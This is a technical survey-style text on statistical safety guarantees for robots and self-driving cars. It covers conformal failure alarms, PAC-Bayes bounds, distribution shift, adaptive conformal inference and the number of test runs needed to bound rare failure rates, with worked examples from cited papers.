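A conformal alarm keeps its miss rate low even when its sensors give almost no information about the danger, but then it sounds nearly all the time. For example, *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a robot with an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. The camera images don't show which until the rice spills. Before calibration, the world model that used only the camera gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the actions that caused a spill. A version with a touch sensor on the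 robot's finger made this mistake once in 50 trials.

The team calibrated both versions on 50 recorded spills with a target miss rate of 12%. The resulting threshold on the predicted spill probability was 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. They then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

| Sensors | Full bottle: spills not prevented | Empty bottle: harmless pours interrupted |
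|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 14% | 82% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 40% |

Both miss rates are consistent with the target. But the camera-only alarm stopped 86% of pours from full bottles and 82% from empty ones, so it barely depends on whether the bottle is full. If half of all bottles are full, the chance that a bottle is full rises only from 50% to 51% when this alarm sounds. With the touch sensor, the chance rises to 68%.

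A hazard can also remain invisible after it has occurred. In the team's other experiment, the robot had to lift a pan of wax from a hotplate before the wax exceeded 72°C. A safety controller with an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of 20 trials, while one with an infrared camera always lifted it. The team took the labels from the infrared camera because the ordinary images could not provide reliable ones. They then trained a third world model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. Its controller lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on board, but it could not measure the heat well and lifted the pan at more variable temperatures.

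### Alarms calibrated on successful runs

Robots that learn household or factory tasks from demonstrations can fail in so many ways that engineers often calibrate alarms on successful runs instead of failed ones. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a network on successful demonstrations and give high scores to unfamiliar observations. They then use further successful runs to compute a threshold that varies over time. With probability at least 1 − α, the score of a new successful run stays below this threshold throughout the run.

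Calibrating the alarm threshold on successful runs bounds the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and α = 0.05, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. If the scores were random numbers, the alarm would sound in 5% of successful runs and 5% of failing ones, missing 95% of failures.

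The fraction of failures such an alarm catches must therefore be measured by experiment. Xu and colleagues measure *balanced accuracy*, the average of the fraction of failures caught and the fraction of successes that raise no alarm. Random guessing scores 50%. Choosing the best of several scores in each setting, they averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. An alarm with 76% balanced accuracy and a 5% false alarm rate would miss 43% of failures.

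*SAFE* (2025) monitors robots run by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements, and predicts failure from the network's internal activity. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the area under the curve averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. It uses recorded failures for training but sets the alarm threshold from successful runs of familiar tasks, so the bound on false alarms doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this method to detect failures when conditions differ from those in training.

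False-alarm guarantees vary in strictness. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) calibrates on whole runs to bound the chance of any false alarm during a run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the "+1" from the conformal formula and so calls its error level approximate. The omission can matter in small samples. With 20 successful runs and α = 0.05, it lowers the threshold from the 20th lowest score to the 19th and raises the false alarm rate from 4.8% (1/21) to 9.5% (2/21). *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) states the guarantee but warns that it does not strictly hold for robots in use, because their data are correlated over time and conditions drift.

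An alarm with high measured accuracy may not be predicting failure. In many tests, a successful run ends when the robot completes its task, while a failed run continues until a time limit. An alarm that waits until most successful runs would have ended can therefore catch every failure. FIPER is a detector that combines the unfamiliarity of the robot's observations with the uncertainty of its planned actions. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced FIPER's score with a count of elapsed time steps and left the calibration unchanged. The step count matched or exceeded FIPER's balanced accuracy on four of five tasks. On one of them, a block-pushing task, the step count scored 97% and FIPER scored 71%.

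The clock's alarms come late, and the clock never significantly outperformed FIPER on a measure that penalises lateness. To confirm the cause, the team recorded 816 new runs and changed only the rule for ending them, which raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%. In a further test with 1,248 runs, adding a visual monitor to data on the robot's state and actions raised the area under the curve by 0.0035, well below the 0.02 the team had set beforehand as a worthwhile gain.

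A conformal bound on false alarms holds even for an alarm based only on elapsed time, just as it does for a good detector. A useful guarantee must therefore specify how early the alarm has to sound, as the guarantee for test pilots does.

### Bounds on both kinds of error

A failure alarm needs limits on both misses and false alarms. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) obtains them with *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds a trained predictor's error on new cases. Each case is one run in a separate environment, such as a room with obstacles. The predictor makes an error if it misses a failure or raises an alarm during a successful run. The environments must be drawn independently from the same distribution, but images within a run may depend on each other.

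The theory applies to a probability distribution over predictors. The team starts with a distribution P₀, trains it into a distribution P on N environments, and draws a predictor from P for use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments, the expected error is at most

training error + √((KL(P, P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)),

where KL(P, P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. If N = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.022 when training changes nothing and 0.055 when the divergence is 50. The team keeps the divergence small by training P₀ on separate environments first. They then train P to minimise the bound itself.

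A low total error can hide a useless predictor. In the paper's example, the outcome depends partly on something the robot can't observe, and 12.5% of cases are failures. The predictor with the lowest total error then never warns, so it misses every failure. Farid and colleagues therefore also bound a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) · miss rate + λ · false alarm rate,

which gives a bound on misses alone for λ = 0 and on false alarms alone for λ = 1. These bounds depend on how many examples of the rarer outcome the data contain, so recording more safe runs does little to tighten the bound on misses.

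The team tested the method on a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images and on a robot arm that grasps mugs. The drone takes half a second to stop, so the predictor had to give at least that much warning. The team used 10,000 simulated environments to train P₀ for the drone and another 10,000 for the bound, and half as many of each for the arm. Here are the results for total error:

| Setting | Runs that fail without an alarm | Guaranteed error | Error in simulation | Errors on hardware |
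|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best controller | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middling controller | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst controller | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

The guaranteed limits on total error are close to the measured errors, which is unusual for bounds on neural networks. The separate bounds on misses and false alarms also followed the measured rates closely in simulation. The guarantees are less impressive when compared with a predictor that never warns, whose total error equals the failure rate. For the best arm controller, the guaranteed limit is 8.7%, while never warning gives an error of 12.4%.

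On hardware, the drone's predictor caught all 11 failures, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't cover the hardware trials, because the training environments were simulated.

Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, the PAC-Bayes guarantee holds with high probability for the one data set the engineers have. For a score fixed in advance, it is also simple to make bad conformal alarms rarer, as the calculation with 59 failures shows, although Farid and colleagues call this non-trivial. The advantage of PAC-Bayes is that it can use the same environments to train the predictor and support the guarantee, and can limit misses and false alarms together.

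### Why a miss rate is not a safety chance

Suppose an alarm misses 5% of failures and sounds in 10% of safe runs. If 1% of runs fail, then 10,000 runs contain 100 failures, of which 95 trigger the alarm. The other 9,900 runs are safe, and the alarm sounds in 990 of them. Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms, or 8.8%, precede a failure. With b as the fraction of runs that fail, Bayes' rule gives

P(failure | alarm) = 0.95b / (0.95b + 0.10(1 − b)).

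The same alarm can therefore mean very different things:

| Runs that fail | Chance of failure after an alarm | Chance of failure without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 51% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.006% |

The two error rates are the same in every row. A supervisor who wants to take over when the safety chance is below 0.85 should respond to the alarm in the first two rows and ignore it in the last two.

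The number on the test pilot's display has the same limitation. It is a *p-value*, the lowest miss rate setting at which the alarm would stay silent. A value of 0.4 means that about 40% of recorded failures looked no more dangerous than the present moment. It doesn't mean that the aircraft has a 40% chance of exceeding its limit, because the calculation doesn't include how often failures occur.

Luo and colleagues note that the proportion of failures in the data doesn't affect their guarantee, since the threshold depends only on the failures. Engineers can therefore seek out dangerous situations to collect failures faster, as long as the failures they collect resemble those that occur in use. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues show that if the miss rate is at most ε and a fraction b of runs fail, then at most a fraction εb of all runs fail without an alarm. In the example with b = 1%, that is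 one run in 2,000.

To estimate the probability of safety from an alarm, engineers need runs with the natural mix of safe and failing cases, in which the alarm is recorded but nobody acts on it. They can then apply histogram binning with two bins, one for runs with an alarm and one for runs without. If 1% of runs fail, the alarm in the example sounds in about 11% of runs, so collecting 1,000 runs with an alarm takes about 9,200 runs. This gives a binned guarantee without a model, accurate to 0.043 with 95% confidence, but it assigns the same probability to every run with an alarm.

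## Do the guarantees survive changed conditions and the system's own influence?

Conditions in use can come to differ from those in the recorded runs in three ways. The environment can change, for example when the racing car moves to a foggier track. The controller can change when engineers retrain it or add a safety filter, so that the car enters bends at different speeds. The predictions can also change what happens next, because a supervisor brakes at a warning or other road users react to a more cautious car. In all three cases, new runs are not exchangeable with the recorded ones, so the guarantees of conformal prediction and histogram binning no longer apply. Each remedy for this replaces exchangeability with another assumption.

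### Reweighting the recorded runs

Suppose half of the recorded runs took place in fog, and the car is moving to a place with fog 80% of the time. If the chance of staying safe after any given image is the same in both places, only the mix of images has changed. Statisticians call this a *covariate shift*. Engineers can correct for it by giving each recorded run a weight w(y), the frequency of its images y in the new conditions divided by their frequency in the recordings. Foggy runs then get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and clear ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In each bin, a weighted fraction of safe runs replaces the plain one:

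s_j = Σ w(y_i) S_i / Σ w(y_i).

In the earlier fog example, this lowers the estimate for a single bin from 0.9 to 0.84, the correct average for the new place.

Gupta and colleagues prove a bound for this estimate with bins of roughly equal size. If every weight lies between L and U, and there are enough runs, then with probability at least 1 − α all B bins simultaneously satisfy

|P(S = 1 | bin j, new conditions) − s_j| ≤ c (U/L)² √(B ln(6B/α) / (2n)),

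where n is the number of runs and c a fixed constant. In the example, U/L is 4, so the bound is 16 times wider than without a shift. Since it shrinks with the square root of n, making up for this takes 256 times as many runs.

The actual loss of precision is much smaller. By a standard approximation, runs with weights w give as much precision as (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted runs, so 60,000 runs count as about 44,000. The loss becomes severe when the new conditions were rare in the recordings. If fog increases from 1% to 50% of runs, the 60,000 runs count as about 2,400. If the recordings include no runs in fog, reweighting is impossible.

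The bound requires known weights. For fog, a weather station could supply them, but for raw images the weight is a ratio of two densities over thousands of pixels. Gupta and colleagues call the problem hopeless if the weights are unknown and can vary arbitrarily. If engineers can estimate the weights with increasing accuracy from unlabelled images of both places, the calibration error approaches zero as the data grow, but there is no bound for a finite data set. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) combines labelled data from the old conditions with unlabelled data from the new ones, and proves an upper bound on the calibration error after the shift.

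Reweighting based on images alone doesn't correct for changes in what happens after a given image. For example, ice can make a road slippery without changing how it looks, and a new controller can take the same bend faster.

### A cap on the size of the change

*Robust conformal prediction* allows any kind of change as long as it is small. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use it to extend the monitors for temporal-logic requirements described earlier. One of their measures of change is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. They assume that this distance is at most ε. A bound that held for 95% of the old runs then holds for at least 95% − ε of the new ones, so engineers can compensate by choosing a stricter level.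 For this distance, their general formula reduces to taking the r-th smallest score, where

r = ⌈(n+1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

With 99 runs, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. The minimum number of runs rises from 9 to 19. If ε is as large as δ, no number of runs gives a finite bound.

This restriction is severe. Raising the share of fog from 50% to 80% gives a total variation distance of at least 0.3 between the old and new runs, which rules out any guarantee of 70% or more. Small physical changes can matter too. In one of the team's tests, a simulated robot arm picks up a box placed at random in a 20-centimetre square. The shift moves the square by one centimetre along both axes. The old and new squares overlap on 90.25% of their area, so the distance between the starting positions is 0.0975, which rules out a 95% guarantee for whole runs. Total variation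 measures how many of the runs are new, but not how different they are. Engineers can instead use the distance between the distributions of nonconformity scores, which is never larger and may be much smaller.

The method worked in a test on simulated F-16 altitudes, in which the standard deviation of the noise increased from 3 to 3.5 feet. The target was 80% coverage. With 2,000 calibration runs, setting ε to 0.142 raised the rank of the bound from 1,601 to 1,885. Over 50 repetitions, only the robust bound achieved the target.

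*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to drone swarms. Reducing the reference speed of five simulated drones from 6 to 5.9 required an ε of 0.172, even when the team measured the distance between scores.

The team estimated ε from hundreds of runs in the new conditions to check the method. Engineers with that many new runs could calibrate on them directly and would not need ε. The team says that in practice ε is often unknown and serves as a tuning parameter. The guarantee then covers every change up to the chosen ε, but engineers still need a reason to believe that the actual change is no larger.

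### Adjusting the level after each prediction

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the data at all. Their method checks each prediction against the outcome and adjusts the level for the next one. If δ is the target error rate, δ_t the level in use at step t, and e_t is 1 when the bound fails and 0 otherwise, then

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

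where γ is a step size. Here is how the level develops for δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05:

| Step | Level in use | Did the bound hold? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | yes | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | yes | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | no | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | no | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.020 | no | −0.025 |
| 6 | −0.025 | yes | −0.020 |

When the level is negative, the method uses an infinite bound, which can't fail. A monitor would then declare nothing safe until the level had climbed back above zero. In the same way, a level above 1 gives a bound that always fails. The level therefore never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Since each error lowers it and each success raises it by fixed amounts, the number of errors can't drift far from the target. After T predictions, the average error rate differs from δ by at most

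(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + γ) / (γT).

With δ₁ = 0.1 and Gibbs and Candès's step size of γ = 0.005, the bound is 181/T, so the average is within 0.01 of the target after 18,100 predictions, or about seven and a half minutes at 40 images a second. Consecutive images can count separately because the proof does not require independence.

The guarantee covers only the average error rate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual guarantee. For example, suppose each lap has 900 predictions in clear air, where the forecast margins are exactly right, followed by 100 in a foggy bend, where they are too optimistic. With γ = 0.005, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.55 during the clear stretch. The method then makes no allowance for error, because at least 90% of past errors were zero. All 100 bounds in the bend fail, which brings the level back to exactly 0.1 for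 the next lap. The error rate is 10% on every lap, as guaranteed, but the monitor is wrong throughout the only dangerous stretch. A step size of 0.05 would reduce this to about 20 failures in a row, but the level would then climb past 1 in clear air and cause needless errors there.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share price volatility. Its coverage over 500-day periods stayed close to the 90% target, while the coverage of a method with a fixed level fell well below the target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. An average over two years of trading may suit an investor, but it doesn't protect a car, which can crash during the first few errors.

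The method also needs the true outcome after each prediction. For a five-second horizon, that outcome arrives 200 images later. If a supervisor takes over in the meantime, nobody learns whether the car would have stayed on the track.

### Making severe errors count more

The adaptive method reacts in the same way to a near miss and a serious crash. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, change this by replacing e_t with a loss

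L_t = e_t (1 + λc_t),

where c_t is the cost of a safety violation, between 0 and 1, and λ is a weight that the engineers choose. With λ = 10, a failed bound that coincides with a violation of cost 0.5 counts as 6 errors, so the level drops by 5.9γ instead of 0.9γ.

The method both monitors and controls the system. A learned function predicts the safety margin after each possible action, and the controller chooses only actions whose predicted margin is at least as large as the current error bound. A violation can therefore happen only when the bound fails, so in the long run violations occur in at most a fraction δ of steps and their average cost is at most δ/λ (0.01 for δ = 0.1 and λ = 10).

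These results hold even if the dynamics are unknown and change over time, but the controller must be able to measure the state and always have an admissible action. Wu and colleagues suggest a backup such as emergency braking. To know that the backup works from every state the car can reach, engineers need much of the knowledge a dynamics model would provide.

The team tested the method on four simulated systems for 10,000 steps each. Here are some of the results for the mountain car, where lower values are better in the last three columns:

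| Method | Target δ | Steps with a violation | Average violation cost, in hundredths | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adaptive | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.376 | −2.06 |
| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.079 | −1.91 |
| Standard adaptive | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.023 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.007 | −1.88 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that their cost-aware method is superior because it has far fewer violations at the same target. But the standard method with a target of 0.01 does better in all three columns than the cost-aware method with a target of 0.1. Much of the improvement on this system may therefore come from greater caution, which engineers could also get by lowering the standard method's target. The cost-aware method does still add a long-run bound on average cost.

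### When warnings and plans change behaviour

Suppose a supervisor takes over whenever the predicted probability of staying on the track is below 0.85. In a foggy bend, the car stays on the track 80% of the time by itself and 98% of the time if the supervisor takes over. A prediction of 0.8 triggers a takeover, so the car stays on the track 98% of the time. If the engineers recalibrate on these runs, the prediction rises to 0.98, the supervisor stops intervening, and the car stays on the track only 80% of the time. No fixed prediction is calibrated in this bend, because the car stays on the track 98% of the time if the prediction is below 0.85 and 80% of the time otherwise.

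The engineers can avoid this by predicting the chance of staying safe if nobody intervenes. They then have to calibrate on runs without interventions, which usually means a closed track or a simulator.

Pedestrians can't be kept from reacting to the car in this way. A car that keeps a wide safety radius around each pedestrian's forecast path may hardly disturb the pedestrians. Calibrating on data from such drives gives a smaller radius, so the car passes closer. Pedestrians then step aside, and their paths may leave the smaller radius.

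Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, address this by changing the car's plan in rounds. They start with a radius r₀ large enough to be safe. In round j, the car carries out its plan many times, and conformal prediction gives a radius q_j that is valid for that plan. The next plan needs a larger radius than q_j to allow for the pedestrians' reaction to the change:

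r_{j+1} = q_j + β · (largest change in the car's commands),

where β limits how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the commands. The new plan depends on the new radius, so the formula is circular. To solve it, the team assumes that the commands change gradually with the radius. Let κ be the resulting limit on how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each metre of change in the radius. If κ is below 1 and q_j is no larger than r_j, the smallest safe choice is

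r_{j+1} = (q_j + κr_j) / (1 + κ).

Suppose the current radius r_j is 2 metres, q_j is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5. The new radius is then 1.2 metres, because shrinking the radius by 0.8 metres can shift a pedestrian's path by up to 0.4 metres, which is added to q_j. The theorem guarantees, with high confidence over the recorded runs, that each new plan is safe with the chosen probability before anyone has tried it. This is an advantage over recalibrating after a change of controller, which requires driving with the new controller first. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3.

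The simulation had one car and one pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a coverage target of 90%. The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. Without the correction for reactions, coverage fell to almost zero in the early rounds. A fixed radius of about 0.54 did no better. Coverage fails when the pedestrian leaves the predicted region, which does not always mean a collision.

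A second test, with a drone flying among five others, is less informative. Every method avoided all collisions, including the methods without the correction, because the other drones had learned to avoid each other. The team set κ to 0.6, which is too high for the convergence proof to apply, although the radius did settle at about 1 metre. They also used the largest of five separate radii, which covers each drone with 90% probability but doesn't guarantee 90% for all five at once.

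The main assumption is that other people's reactions change gradually with the car's commands, at a rate the engineers can bound. A pedestrian who waits for a fast car but crosses in front of a slightly slower one violates this assumption. Like the earlier planner for pedestrians, this one needs a model of the car.

### Adapting to new images without labels

Mao and colleagues use *test-time adaptation* to help the judge in their forecast-then-judge design cope with distorted images. For each forecast, they make several altered copies, for example by cropping or adding noise, and average the judge's outputs. They then adjust the network by one small step that reduces the *entropy* of the average p̄,

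−p̄ ln p̄ − (1 − p̄) ln(1 − p̄),

which is largest at p̄ = 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. This rewards the judge for giving consistent and confident answers. As described earlier, it made the racing-car judge much less likely to take unsafe forecasts for safe.

Better classification doesn't imply better calibration. If the true chance of staying safe after some image is 0.6 and the judge's average output is also 0.6, lowering the entropy pushes the output towards 1 and makes it overconfident. Engineers can recalibrate the adapted outputs on labelled runs, but the resulting guarantee covers only the conditions of those runs. They also can't tell from unlabelled images that a road has become icy if it looks the same.

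Mao and colleagues state that adaptation addresses distorted images but not unfamiliar trajectories. They rely on their conformal intervals for unfamiliar trajectories, and expect the intervals to widen when the car meets something new. Their algorithm doesn't ensure this, because it fixes each bin's bound in advance. An unfamiliar situation gets a wider interval only if its prediction falls into a bin with a larger bound.

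### Do model-based guarantees hold up better?

A wrong perception model voids a model-based guarantee, just as a wrong grip coefficient does. Suppose a car crashes only if its camera misses an obstacle three times in a row, and the misses are independent. With a 5% miss rate estimated from daytime recordings, the model gives a crash probability of 1 in 8,000. If the miss rate at dusk is 30%, the true probability at dusk is 1 in 37. The guarantee can therefore fail even when the model of the car's dynamics is exactly right.

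Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between a simulator and the real system as a distribution shift, and the same reasoning applies to any model that gives probabilities. If the model puts the chance of staying safe at 0.98 and the total variation distance between modelled and real runs is at most 0.05, the real chance is at least 0.93. But small errors accumulate over a run, so if the modelled probabilities for the next state are off by up to 0.001 at each step, the distance can reach 0.18 after 200 steps.

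This correction can be useless when a physical constant in the model is wrong. A deterministic model with slightly too much grip predicts a slightly wrong position after every hard braking, so the modelled and real runs may never coincide, in which case the distance is 1. However, a dynamics model lets engineers express the error as a range for the constant. If they know only that the grip coefficient lies between 0.6 and 0.82, they can calculate every speed limit with 0.6, and the guarantee then holds for every value in the range.

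A model can also make a change easier to detect. With a grip coefficient of 0.82, full braking should decelerate the car at about 8 metres per second squared. If the car manages only 5.9, the coefficient has fallen to 0.6, and the engineers learn this from one stop on a straight. A supervisor who only counts departures has to wait for the car to leave the track. Tracking forecast errors could reveal the change sooner, even without a model, but wouldn't show how it affects the safe speed on a bend with no data. The grip equation gives a new speed limit for every bend. For a radius of 30 metres, the limit falls from 15.5 to 13.3 metres per second.

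This works only if the change affects a quantity in the model and shows up in the measurements before it becomes dangerous. Taking a bend of 50-metre radius at 10 metres per second without sliding shows only that the grip coefficient is at least 0.2, so a cautious driver may not notice that the road has become slippery. The form of the equation must also still be correct. On standing water, grip falls as speed rises, so a coefficient measured at low speed would give limits that are too high. If low sun blinds the camera, equations for the tyres don't help, and the engineers need new recordings just as they would without a model.

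## How many runs are needed when failures are rare?

Most examples so far have used failure chances of 1% or more. A car that left the road that often would be too dangerous to carry passengers. Showing that failures are much rarer takes far more runs, and because nearly all of them end safely, each one provides little information.

### Runs without a failure

Suppose n independent runs all stay safe. If the failure chance is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, engineers can rule out every p for which this probability is below 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

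n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A clean record of n runs therefore supports a failure chance of at most about 3/n.

| Failure chance to rule out | Clean runs needed | Driving time at five seconds per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 42 hours |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | 173 days |

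For 2,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.0015. Hoeffding's inequality gave 0.03 for the same runs, twenty times as high, because it allows for far more random variation than rare events have. A conformal bound at a level of 1 in 10,000 needs only 9,999 calibration runs, but its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

The table shows the minimum amount of driving, which is enough only if no run fails. If one run fails, the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p runs. A system that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure chance is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure chance must be about 1/28 of the limit.

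Estimating a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. With x observed failures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires 96 failures, or about 96/p runs if each run fails with probability p. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied both calculations to deaths on US roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a rate this low to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. They concluded that test drives alone cannot establish how safe the cars are before they go on sale.

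In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor points out that such calculations describe the best possible case, in which nothing changes between testing and use. The contributor would rather ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. For example, suppose design reviews leave them 90% sure that the chance of failure is 1 in a million, with a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. After 30,000 clean runs, Bayes' rule reduces that 10% to 0.6%. This conclusion is much stronger than the clean runs support by themselves, but it depends on the 90% from the reviews.

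### Every bin needs its own runs

Suppose the engineers sort situations into ten equally common bins and want to rule out a failure probability p of 1 in 10,000 or higher in each. At 95% confidence per bin, that takes about 3/p, or 30,000, failure-free runs in each bin and 300,000 in total. For all ten limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must hold with 99.5% confidence, which raises the requirement to about 5.3/p runs per bin and 530,000 in total. The general bound for histogram binning would require about 19/p, or 190,000, runs per bin.

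Some bins are usually rarer than others. If a bin contains 1 in 1,000 situations, collecting 53,000 runs in it takes 53 million runs in total. The engineers can reduce that total if they know how to produce those situations, for example by driving on foggy days, but not if the bin is defined only by a predictor's output and they don't know what causes that output.

Bins with low outputs are much easier to check than bins with high outputs. If the predictor outputs 0.8, failures are common, and 600 runs are enough to estimate the average chance of staying safe to within 0.055. If the predictor outputs 0.999999, ruling out an average chance of 0.9999 or lower takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out anything below 0.999999 takes about three million.

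### Choosing a controller within a risk limit

The counts above apply to one finished controller. Engineers still choosing among many controllers also need data about the alternatives. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) proves how much data this takes in a simplified setting, the *chance-constrained Markov decision process*. The system has S states and A actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The learner doesn't know these probabilities, but can choose any state and action and sample the next state.

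Each step t has a safety cost c_t between 0 and 1. A *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, is acceptable if

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … > d) ≤ δ,

where d is the permitted total cost and δ the permitted risk of exceeding it. The factor γ, slightly below 1, reduces the weight of later costs, so that roughly H = 1/(1 − γ) steps matter. The margin ρ describes how much room the problem leaves: at least one policy has a risk of δ − ρ or less. Lu and Yi prove that any learner that finds an acceptable policy with probability at least 2/3 needs, in the worst case, at least

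constant × S · A · H / ρ²

samples. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the data. If the policy must also perform its task nearly as well as the best one with that margin, the bound gains a second term.

In their hardest case, each state has one hidden safest action. It leads to failure with probability 1/(4H), and every other action's failure probability is 128ρ/H higher. Too many wrong choices use up the margin, so the learner has to identify the safest action in at least 31 of every 32 states. The number of samples needed to tell two such probabilities apart is roughly their variance divided by the square of their difference. Apart from constants, this is (1/H)/(ρ/H)², or H/ρ², for each action in each state.

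The permitted risk δ in this case is about 0.22, so setting the margin ρ to one in a million does not prove that rare failures require 10^12 samples. Outcomes vary less when failures are rare, so testing one policy takes roughly δ/ρ² runs. If the margin is half the permitted risk, that is roughly 4/δ runs, which grows at the same rate as the zero-failure bound as δ shrinks. The theorem also counts single steps rather than whole runs.

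Lu and Yi check a finished policy on 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² whole runs per constraint, where m is the number of constraints and ζ is the accepted chance of error. With one constraint, ζ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.01, this is 73,778 runs, which is more than necessary for small risks. If the limit is 2% and the policy's true risk is 1%, engineers could test it on 2,000 runs and accept it if at most 28 fail. The chance of rejecting this policy would be below 5%, and so would the chance of accepting one with a true risk of 2%.

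The lower bound holds whether or not the learner builds a model. The paper's method builds one by estimating the transition probabilities once, then reuses them to check every candidate policy instead of recording new runs for each. It comes close to the lower bound if each action has only a few possible outcomes and a planning program can solve the resulting optimisation problem. It also requires a finite list of states that the learner can observe, which a camera does not provide. In a simulated power grid with a permitted risk of 15%, the method found the best policy in all 60 trials with 5,000 samples per state and action.

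### Making a simulator fail more often

A simulated run takes few resources, but observing rare failures takes many runs. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a robot that fails in 3.6 of 10,000 runs. Plain simulation takes about 2,800 runs to produce one failure and 280,000 to produce 100.

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for this. In the earlier example, a car crashes only after three missed detections in a row, which happens in 1 of 8,000 runs at a 5% miss rate. If the engineers raise the simulated miss rate to 50%, the car crashes in one run out of eight. Each of the three misses is now ten times as likely, so every crash gets a weight of 0.1³ = 0.001. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. On average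 it is 1/8 × 0.001, which is again 1 in 8,000.

With 2,800 such runs, the standard error is 5% of the estimate. Plain simulation would need 3.2 million runs for the same accuracy.

*Splitting* leaves the miss rate unchanged and saves the simulator's state whenever a run gets closer to a crash. The engineers start 22,800 runs and keep the 1,140 or so in which the camera misses once. They start another 22,800 runs from those saved states, keep the ones with a second miss, and repeat the process for the third. The product of the three fractions estimates the crash probability, and its standard error is also about 5%. This takes 68,400 runs, most of them short. If a crash required a fourth miss, it would be 20 times rarer, but splitting would need only one more stage and somewhat more runs in each. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that in favourable cases, the number of runs these methods need grows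 roughly with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the approach also found rare failures of a commercial self-driving truck system in simulations where plain sampling found none.

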